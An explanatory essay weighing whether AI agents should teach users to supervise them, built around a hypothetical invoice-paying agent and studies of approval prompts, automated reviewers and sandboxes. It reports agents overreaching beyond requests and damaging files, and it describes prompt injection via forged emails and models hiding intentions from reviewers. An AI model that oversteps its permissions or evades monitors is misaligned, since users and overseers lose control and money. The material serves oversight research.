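# Should AI agents teach their users to supervise them?

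## What it means for an agent to teach its supervisor

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, editing files or paying bills, whereas a chatbot only answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal by using tools, and excludes programs that only complete a line of code. Agents misread requests, lose track of context and overlook their own errors, and some of their actions are irreversible. Companies that sell agents therefore rely in part on users to supervise them, which means noticing, stopping or correcting mistakes. Many researchers call this work oversight.

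Supervising an agent is a new job for most of the people who now do it. An agent could train them during the first weeks of use by explaining what it does, letting them practise on decisions that matter little, and asking for confirmations often at first and rarely later. A confirmation is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve or refuse one action or plan. This training is a form of onboarding, the teaching a new user gets before or during first use. An ordinary permission prompt protects the user on one occasion, and only if she can judge what it shows her. The aim of teaching is for her to later catch, without help, an error she would once have missed.

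### An agent that handles the invoices

In a hypothetical joinery firm with eight staff, the office manager connects an agent to the company mailbox, the accounting software and the bank. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders, queues payments, answers suppliers and reminds customers who pay late. The manager used to do this work herself, in about a day a week.

Many of the agent's errors would be noticed without anyone checking for them, since a customer who gets the wrong email will usually write back puzzled. Others are silent defects, which show up only if someone looks for them. Suppose a timber merchant sends an invoice for £1,840, hears nothing, and sends it again from a new billing system under a new number. The agent pays both, and the visible checks pass because the supplier is genuine and the amount matches an order.

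### Four ways to supervise

From interviews with 17 experienced developers, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of supervision. In what they call a priori control, the user sets limits before the work starts. For example, the joinery manager might let the agent read mail but not send it, or cap each payment at £500. In co-planning, the user and agent agree on a plan together. The agent might list the twelve invoices it plans to pay on Friday, and the manager might remove one. Real-time monitoring means watching the work and interrupting it. Post hoc review means checking the work afterwards, for example by reading the payments log on Monday.

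Each way of supervising an agent has a weakness. A limit works while the manager is asleep, but only against dangers she thought of in advance, and a £500 cap that stops the duplicate timber bill also stops the original. A plan shows two payments to the same merchant side by side, where she may notice them. Watching lets her stop a payment before it leaves, but only if she is there. Review comes too late to stop the payment, but she can still phone the merchant and ask for the money back. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* advises users to write limits into the request itself and warns that an approval "does not reverse work already completed".

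In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found much the same practices when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants set constraints in advance, followed the work as it ran and reviewed it afterwards. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes. Both studies concern people who build software for a living, and 12 of the 17 developers in the earlier one worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Even these users settled for efficient rather than thorough supervision. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, much as an office manager might take a balanced ledger as proof that every payment was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other groups of users to find supervision harder.

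### What current agents ask by default

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agents on the market in April 2026. Of these, 16 let users set the scope of the agent's access, 15 asked for approval while running, and 14 accepted written rules. The big companies' defaults have since diverged.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. On 14 August 2026, that changed for new sessions on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user.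 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking before it acts. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

This is a form of automatic approval, in which actions run without asking the user, with an automated check added. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's health-privacy configuration. Users can still switch to manual mode, which brings back the prompts, plan mode, which holds all edits until the user approves a plan, or a third mode, which lets edits through for people who would rather read the changes afterwards. Anthropic says it changed the default because users approved nearly every prompt anyway, though it still recommends that users personally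 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something, and keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, according to Meta (2026). Users decide whether it may send their mail or only read it. A separate system, Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Tasks classed as low-risk don't need approval. Meta advertises Muse as having "no learning curve".

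OpenAI's rival product is a family of always-on agents called Dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own, partly through custom rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the United States approve a dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television the user bought has dropped in price, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

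So a manager who gave her invoices to Muse or to a dot could expect to approve purchases, while in most Claude apps an automated check would usually decide for her. Anthropic's and Meta's defaults depend on the kind of action and the user's settings, not on how well she judges. Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, says in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that users have to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". But a user can grow more comfortable for ten weeks without becoming more competent, because nothing went wrong or because nobody noticed when something did.

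### Knowing the work and knowing the agent

Catching the duplicate timber bill takes two separate skills, knowing the work and knowing the agent. The manager has to know that this merchant delivers once a month, so two bills in a fortnight are odd. She also has to know that the agent recognises duplicates by invoice number, where it keeps its payment queue, and which button halts the queue.

A supervisor can learn fairly specific things about how an agent fails. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could apply in the joinery office. An overeager agent does more than the user wanted, such as paying a disputed bill when told to clear the backlog. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance when it tidies an address list without realizing that the delivery drivers share it. In a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted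 in an email or web page hijacks the agent, so a forged message from a supplier could lead it to change the bank details on file. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice.

A bookkeeper with thirty years' experience may know invoices thoroughly but have no idea that the agent may follow instructions in an email, while her nephew may know all about prompt injection but never have seen a credit note. Even professionals have patchy knowledge of their agents. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understood their agents through outputs, changes and logs, but were much less sure what went on behind them. Proposals for an agent that teaches deal mostly with this gap in knowledge of the agent. As for the work itself, the worry is that the manager, who already knows it, will forget it.

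### How supervision fails, and two ideas from teaching

Researchers describe two ways supervision goes wrong. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, as when the manager stops opening the payments log because it has been clean for three weeks. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not report it. An example is when she opens the log, sees that the agent has marked the second timber bill "matched", and moves on.

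Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times, a familiar finding from research on browser warnings. Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work. It is part of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, since the person who must step in when the machine fails no longer gets the practice.

Two further terms come from the study of teaching. Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do what she cannot yet do alone, such as a confirmation that sets the invoice beside the delivery note. Fading is the withdrawal of that support as the learner shows skill. If the prompts stop because ten weeks have passed, or because the manager clicked a box to turn them off, that is not fading, since neither shows that she has learned to do the check herself.

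### Early for the user, early for the technology

"Early deployment" can mean any user's first weeks with an agent, whenever they start, or the first years in which such agents are in general use. At the moment the two coincide. Muse and Dots both appeared in September 2026, so in early December only testers have three months' experience of either. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, justified the limited first release of Dots partly by saying it would help the company and its users learn how people actually use Dots.

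The distinction affects how long an argument for teaching holds. In the first years, agents change while people are using them. A subscriber who learned to read Claude Code's prompts in July would have found most of them gone from new sessions by September, unless she had chosen her own settings. Lessons about one version's weak spots can go out of date with the next. An argument for teaching based on agents' unreliability also weakens as they improve, but one based on newcomers' unfamiliarity with their agent does not expire in the same way.

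### Week one and week ten

Suppose the joinery firm's agent teaches the manager to supervise it. In the first week it pays nothing without confirmation, and each confirmation request shows the invoice next to the order and the bank details on file. When the timber merchant's first bill arrives, the agent asks the manager what she would check, then gives its own view. It tells her that it could miss a duplicate invoice with a new number, and that the delivery note would show whether the invoice was a duplicate. It also has her halt a payment run worth a few pounds for practice. All this takes her perhaps two hours.

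By week ten she has made enough sound decisions that small invoices from known suppliers go through automatically. The agent still asks about new bank details and any sum over £500. It also sometimes plants a known mistake, called a seeded error, in a practice queue from which no money can leave, to see whether she catches it. If she misses it, the agent goes back to asking her to confirm that kind of invoice. When the merchant's duplicate invoice arrives, the agent asks her about it, and she checks the delivery note.

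An agent that does not teach its user might start with as many approval prompts as one that does, each showing a name, an amount and two buttons. The user reads them carefully in the first week, but by the tenth she approves them in a second or has switched them off, and a duplicate payment goes through. Alternatively, the agent might never ask for her approval. In that case, an automated check reviews the payments from the first day, and she doesn't know where the log is.

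By week ten, there would be few prompts in either office. Prompts from the teaching agent became rare because the manager had shown that she could judge them, while those from the other agent may have become rare because she had clicked "approve" so often. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. This story is invented, and it could have gone differently. The manager might have forgotten the delivery note by week twenty, the agent might have been wrong about its own weakness, and a good automated check might have stopped the duplicate without taking two hours of anyone's time.

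### The rival views

Supporters of teaching argue that users will still have to catch agents' mistakes, and that they form their checking habits in the first weeks. Opponents argue that users learn enough from experience and that automated checks catch more mistakes than users do. Some critics agree that users need lessons but don't want the agent to give them, since it may leave out the errors that matter most, through ignorance or otherwise. Others doubt that anyone can teach vigilance, or expect the effects of the lessons to wear off. Some would phase out confirmations as the user's skill grows, while others would keep them permanently wherever a mistake is costly or irreversible. Those who worry mainly about deskilling say that knowing the agent is of little use to a manager who has forgotten how to do the invoices, so she should keep doing some of them by hand.

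## The case for agents that teach supervision

Supporters of teaching start from a problem older than AI agents, which Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*. In process plants and aircraft cockpits, a computer did the routine control while a human operator watched it and took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has monitored for long enough, with no practice at the controls, may be a beginner again. The operator also has to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, which calls for more skill than usual.

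She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had learned by doing the work manually, skills their successors would lack. The joinery manager did the invoices herself before she had the agent, but her successor may never have matched an invoice to a delivery note.

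Bainbridge argued that operators taught only theory in a classroom would probably understand little of it and remember less, because this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback. She suggested a period of manual control in every shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practice on a simulator. Because a simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of, she also wanted operators to practise general strategies. This favours lessons during the work over a tutorial video. But she also noted that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking. If an agent tells the manager to check the delivery note every time, the manager may learn to check it only when told.

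The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that calculators took a generation to weaken people's mental arithmetic, while AI is overtaking experts within months. The article is an opinion piece, and the benchmark scores it cites measure how fast models improve, not how fast their supervisors lose skill.

### Told to check, seldom shown how

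Companies that sell agents tell users to check the agents' work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) quotes verbs such as "audit", "review" and "double-check" from guidelines and interface messages, and says that the means to do these things effectively are "virtually absent". That is too strong for products that have plan modes, activity logs and permission settings, but these features don't teach users when to use them.

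*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) illustrates the point with OpenAI's 2025 launch of an agent mode in ChatGPT. OpenAI assured users that "you're always in control", since the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh answer that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they name four requirements: users must know the system's abilities and limits, see its actions, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Approval prompts and undo buttons help users intervene, but intervention depends on the other three requirements.

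Users may not realise that they need help with supervision. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in supervision. The sample is very small, but the finding is plausible, since a manager who skims a payment and hears nothing more about it has no reason to think she skimmed.

Some companies offer lessons in supervision outside the agent. Anthropic's *practical ways to get started*, part of its online courses, advises teams to give an agent one visible job, review the results for the first few days, and widen its permissions for a kind of task once it has done that kind of task well several times in a row. The advice is sensible, but it bases permissions on the agent's record rather than the user's judgement.

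### Six kinds of support

Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest recent account of why supervisors need help. Relying on studies of deskilling, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI weakens the attention and judgement that supervision requires. They propose six kinds of support.

Friction makes the user think at important moments. Before showing its recommendation, the agent might require the joinery manager to record whether she would pay the timber bill, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor her. It might also let her choose whether to see the recommendation. At a high-stakes step, the agent could ask what assumption her approval rests on, or hold the payment until she has explicitly verified it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike such systems.

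Because the user's attention is scarce, the limits on what the agent may do alone are set so that it needs her approval only in cases that require judgement. The agent submits related actions as one batch, and software checks whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the totals add up.

Monitoring tracks the supervisor herself. It is a bad sign if her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, or if she stops asking for more information as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting deliberate errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. They admit that all this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use in performance reviews. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. A practice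 queue that is clearly labeled as practice avoids some of this problem, but the supervisor then knows when to pay attention.

Exercises would maintain the underlying skill. A user who handles invoices would regularly do some without the agent, learn what kinds of error to expect in fluent output, and learn to notice when her attention is flagging. Supervisors would also take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long periods of monitoring. The person who approves an action would have the expertise to judge it, gain nothing from its approval, and have no target for the number of approvals.

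Breaks, rotations and seeded errors have the advantage of working even when the supervisor's judgement has already declined. But the inventory is a proposal drawn from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and Mitchell and colleagues call for others to test it on agents.

They also assign the work to people. Developers should build friction, better decisions and monitoring into the product, while deployers, the organisations that use agents, should provide training, breaks and suitable roles. They mention in passing "guardian agents" that could watch for failing supervision and alert the user, and agents that adapt to her behaviour, but they do not ask the agent to teach. Passi and Singh divide the duty in the same way. Dhanorkar and colleagues ask builders to provide guides to configuring an agent and to show its limits and defaults early. Samir Passi is an author of all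 three works, so their agreement counts for less than that of three independent sources would.

### From supporting the user to teaching her

Much of that plan depends on an employer. The joinery firm has eight staff and perhaps nobody who could rotate with the office manager, and someone who uses Muse at home has no deployer. For these users, the product would have to provide the exercises and well-timed questions, and the agent is the part of it they deal with every day.

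The agent also has the details of her case. It is about to pay £1,840 to this merchant, it has both invoices, and it could record which requests she examined and which she approved without checking. A general course could only tell her that duplicates happen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) concludes from 695 documented incidents that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set the agent up, not only on the model. An agent with access to its own settings could teach her where the stop control is in her office's setup, though teaching can't make up for a missing control.

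Few researchers argue outright that agents should teach their users. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, part of a report by the research community that studies autonomous and multi-agent systems. They call learning by the human "equally important" to learning by the agent, and point out that an agent can complete a task or explain it without improving anyone's understanding. They say that to teach well, an agent needs a model of the learner and must choose each time whether to demonstrate, explain, ask or let her practise. They write about collaboration in general, though they do want tests of whether users rely on the agent appropriately and keep their skills.

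Mirsky and colleagues treat teaching as an action whose future benefit the agent must weigh against what it gives up by explaining instead of acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hours of lessons cost the joinery firm £40 of the manager's time and raise her chance of catching a duplicate from 30% to 60%. If one £1,840 duplicate turns up a year, the lessons save £552 a year on average. If an automated check already stops nine duplicates in ten, the saving drops to about £55, which is barely more than the lessons cost in the first year. So the case depends heavily on how many errors reach the user and how much a lesson improves her judgement.

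Other support comes from narrower settings. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), on computer guidance for screen reader users, describes a participant whose coding agent accidentally emptied an Excel file. It argues that users need to learn to intervene and recover, and that step-by-step AI guidance can help them get to know automated tools. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), on agents that encounter manipulative web pages, proposes that confirmations include "informed scaffolding" showing what the agent inspected, because users could not tell whether it had looked for manipulation. For extended reality, meaning virtual and augmented environments, *Self++* (2026) recommends support that fades as the user's competence stabilises and that the user can slow, pause or override. Together, these proposals come close to the teaching agent in the joinery office, though each addresses only part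 of it.

Current agents may not teach supervision well without further training. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) found a conflict between assisting, which rewards a quick answer, and tutoring, which sometimes requires withholding the answer.

Teaching could also help people outside the office, because developers train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. A manager who refuses the duplicate gives developers better information than one who approves everything.

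### Why the first weeks

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, describes early deployment as the phase when users form their habits of reliance and many later failures begin. He therefore treats onboarding as a course with measurable results. Users practise on selected failures, see how a small change in the input can flip the system's answer, and get cards listing when to trust the system and when to double-check it. They then learn to intervene using controls that let them preview and undo changes. Lee has in mind decision-support systems, such as those for medical triage, and he doesn't test his claim about timing, which is a premise of the framework.

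The best evidence on timing comes from cars. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied drivers of Volvos with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. They counted handling electronics or taking hands off the wheel as disengagement. At first, drivers disengaged about as often with the system as without it. After a month of using it, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

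Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot, which reminded them to pay attention when it detected no movement of the steering wheel. Quartz reports that between the first week and the fourth, first reminders rose by 26% while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers got quicker at satisfying the alerts, but they also looked away from the road more. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, commented that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

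An office manager who learns that supervision means pressing "approve" could develop similar habits, perhaps within a month. The comparison is limited because watching a road is continuous work, while judging invoices involves separate decisions, and because the Autopilot study had only 14 drivers. Both studies observed how habits changed, but neither tested whether better lessons in week one would have changed habits in week four.

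Early mistakes also cost less if users start small. A manager who wrongly approves a £12 order of screws can learn from a £12 mistake. But small tasks can also teach users not to watch their agents. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work, and the researchers suspect this was because the developers delegated small, quick tasks that hardly needed watching. An agent that used easy tasks to teach supervision would have to include something in them worth finding.

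### Won't people simply adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the objection that people may learn to supervise agents without being taught by the agents, just as they learned to judge search results without lessons from the search engine. First, search engines return results for users to evaluate, whereas agents take actions over many steps that users have to follow and authorise. Second, users already report losing focus and skill, which fits brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

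The comparison with search is the best of these arguments, but it shows only that supervising an agent is harder to learn, and people do learn hard things by practice. The self-reports and brain recordings add little, because writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone catches errors such as duplicate invoices. The argument from speed also weakens the case for teaching, since lessons go out of date too.

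Bainbridge gives a better answer, because the knowledge she describes grows through use and feedback. Someone who clicks on a bad search result usually finds out within seconds. The manager who approves a second payment for the same timber may never find out, and she then concludes from experience that approving was right. The Autopilot drivers did adapt, but to the reminders. This is a good reason to doubt that users will learn to catch hidden defects unaided. It is weaker where errors are easy to notice, and it does not establish that an agent's lessons would work any better.

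## The case that users do not need lessons from the agent

Two groups think users don't need lessons from the agent, for nearly opposite reasons. The first trusts users to learn supervision on the job. The second doubts that users will supervise well even with lessons, and wants the protection built into the software. Evidence that people review badly therefore weakens the first group's argument and strengthens the second's.

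### Learning by use

The best evidence that users learn to supervise agents by using them comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people work with Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran under full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which suggests that they were not simply growing complacent. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

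Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise the agent. A newcomer who is asked to approve every command has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse at the prompt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls "active monitoring". On this reading, users gradually stop confirming each command as they get better at supervising, and nobody has to teach them. Anthropic also concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

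Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions had less to do with mistakes. For example, 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue on their own. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or supply missing context in about 3% of turns.

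These figures can't show whether the interruptions were well judged. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20 turns out of 100. A user who interrupts nine of the bad turns catches nine mistakes, while one who interrupts nine turns at random catches about two, yet both have an interruption rate of 9%. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes Claude made and how many the user let through.

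Anthropic offers other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers may have approved each action because of that setting. The most experienced users may also have differed from casual users from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

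Software is also an unusually forgiving field to learn in, because a programmer can test the agent's work before releasing it. The joinery manager has no such tests for supplier payments. Anthropic expects the shift to monitoring to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, experience may not help with hidden errors, since one experiment found that experience did not predict who caught defects.

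In a separate analysis of conversations with Claude more generally, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 after further controls for things such as the model and the country. This fits learning by doing, although people who got poor results may have left before six months. The analysis also counts a conversation as successful if Claude judged that the user got what they wanted, so a manager who wanted her invoices paid could count as a success even if one was paid twice.

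### Knowing the job may matter more than knowing the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A model rated each user's expertise at the task. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of their sessions, a standard that required hard evidence such as passing tests. The rate was 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices failed without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

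A programming background mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case the script gets wrong at month-end.

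The joinery manager is that sort of expert. She learned invoices by doing them, so she already has the working grasp of the subject that accounts for most of the gain in Anthropic's data. An opponent of lessons can fairly ask what a tutorial on the agent would add.

Anthropic did not measure what users knew about the agent's weaknesses, so its data can't show whether that knowledge affects success. It also rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating therefore includes some skill at supervision, and its link with success can't show that knowledge of the job produces good supervision. A session with passing tests may also contain an undetected defect.

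### Lessons nobody asked for

The manager connected the agent to spend less time on invoices, and in the first week it asks her what she would check on a timber bill. She may reasonably find this irritating. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The document describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and says Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. A compulsory course for an experienced office manager fits badly with these principles.

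The same document counts supporting a person's growth as a form of real care, and treats the case differently if the user has said she wants to improve. Its coding example also concerns teaching someone to do the work, whereas the proposed lessons explain how the agent can fail. A plumber who shows a customer the stopcock before leaving is not being paternalistic, though he would be if he made her practise using it repeatedly. The objection is even weaker when a mistake would harm other people. The money in the joinery firm's account isn't the manager's own, and her employer could require the lesson as it might require training on the bandsaw.

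Slowness is a more practical problem, because impatient users may switch off the protection they have. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moved to a mode with no enforced limits or wrote rules allowing any command that began with "python". According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users would be just as impatient with a lesson that holds up the Friday payment run. If they can skip it, many will, perhaps including those who need it most.

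### Taking the job away from the user

People who want protection built into the software argue that permission prompts achieve little. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automated review, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer shown 97 harmless commands in 100 would also approve 97. What users do with the harmful commands matters more.

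Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, among ordinary prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Untaught users therefore added almost no protection beyond what the reviewer provided. Lessons would have to improve users' performance enormously to make much difference, though a supporter of teaching would say that the other 110 commands are the reason to give them.

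The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own work. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, agrees that automated review is better than constantly prompting users. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

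A sandbox does this by restricting the agent to part of a computer. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can reach, from an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that limits both the files the agent can touch and the servers it can contact. A hijacked agent could send out any secrets it found if its network access weren't limited, and if its file access weren't limited, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. When Claude Code runs on the web, the user's login credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks each request before attaching them.

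In the joinery office, a separate program could hold the bank login and release payments only to accounts on an approved list. A forged email with new bank details would then fail even if the manager had never heard of prompt injection. But the duplicate timber bill would still go through, because the agent has to be able to pay bills and the list doesn't show which ones the firm owes. Technical restrictions also have gaps. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures, some of which involved network routes it had permitted.

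Automated review can decide some cases that a sandbox can't. In Claude Code, a fast filter decides whether to allow each action of a risky type, erring towards blocking, and a slower model reasons about whatever the filter flags. Both see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could bias them towards approval. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

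OpenAI's version of automated review checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer refused 7 of the remaining 720, and Codex found a safer route for 4 of those, leaving 3 for the user. Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720, and even extensive teaching is unlikely to keep someone attentive through that many requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated review is no guarantee and would not reliably stop a model that hid its intentions behind a harmless-looking request.

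Some failures that look like the user's fault are also design failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and a few reports fell into both groups. A short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A prompt that stated the command's effect would help the user more than a lesson in being suspicious of such prompts.

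### Plain prompts and poor refusals

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people prompts that did state the effect. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for those tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond the request such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

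One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions run and left the rest for the participant to decide. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the agent got permission | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
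|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

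The rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to make the decisions later in the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Yet they felt no less in control than the other groups. Even for private data, where a "never" rule would have stopped two overreaching actions and blocked nothing useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

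Requiring approval of each action worked slightly better than automated review, by about six percentage points, but with 78 people in the two groups, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether humans or machines judge better. The automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. In effect, Yan compared people who had to make 18 decisions with people who had to make ten, and found that having fewer decisions made no clear difference to how they judged the overreach.

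Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which was harmless even though the agent had no instruction to do it. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, an overreaching action came to a participant under an "ask" rule and matched an example to which that person had answered "never" before the simulation began. Participants approved 24 of these actions.

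To people who distrust user review, this experiment shows that users are a weak check even when prompts are clear. Supporters of teaching can reply that nobody had taught the participants anything, and that the session lasted about 11 minutes with no real money at stake. Yan didn't test a lesson, so we can't know from this experiment whether one would have helped. But the results make it harder to believe that better wording would be enough.

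### What the user wanted

Automated reviewers have the most trouble judging whether a user has consented to an action. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

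The agent can ask when it is unsure, so the user does not have to know when to step in. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic admits that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that is confident the two timber bills are separate has no reason to ask.

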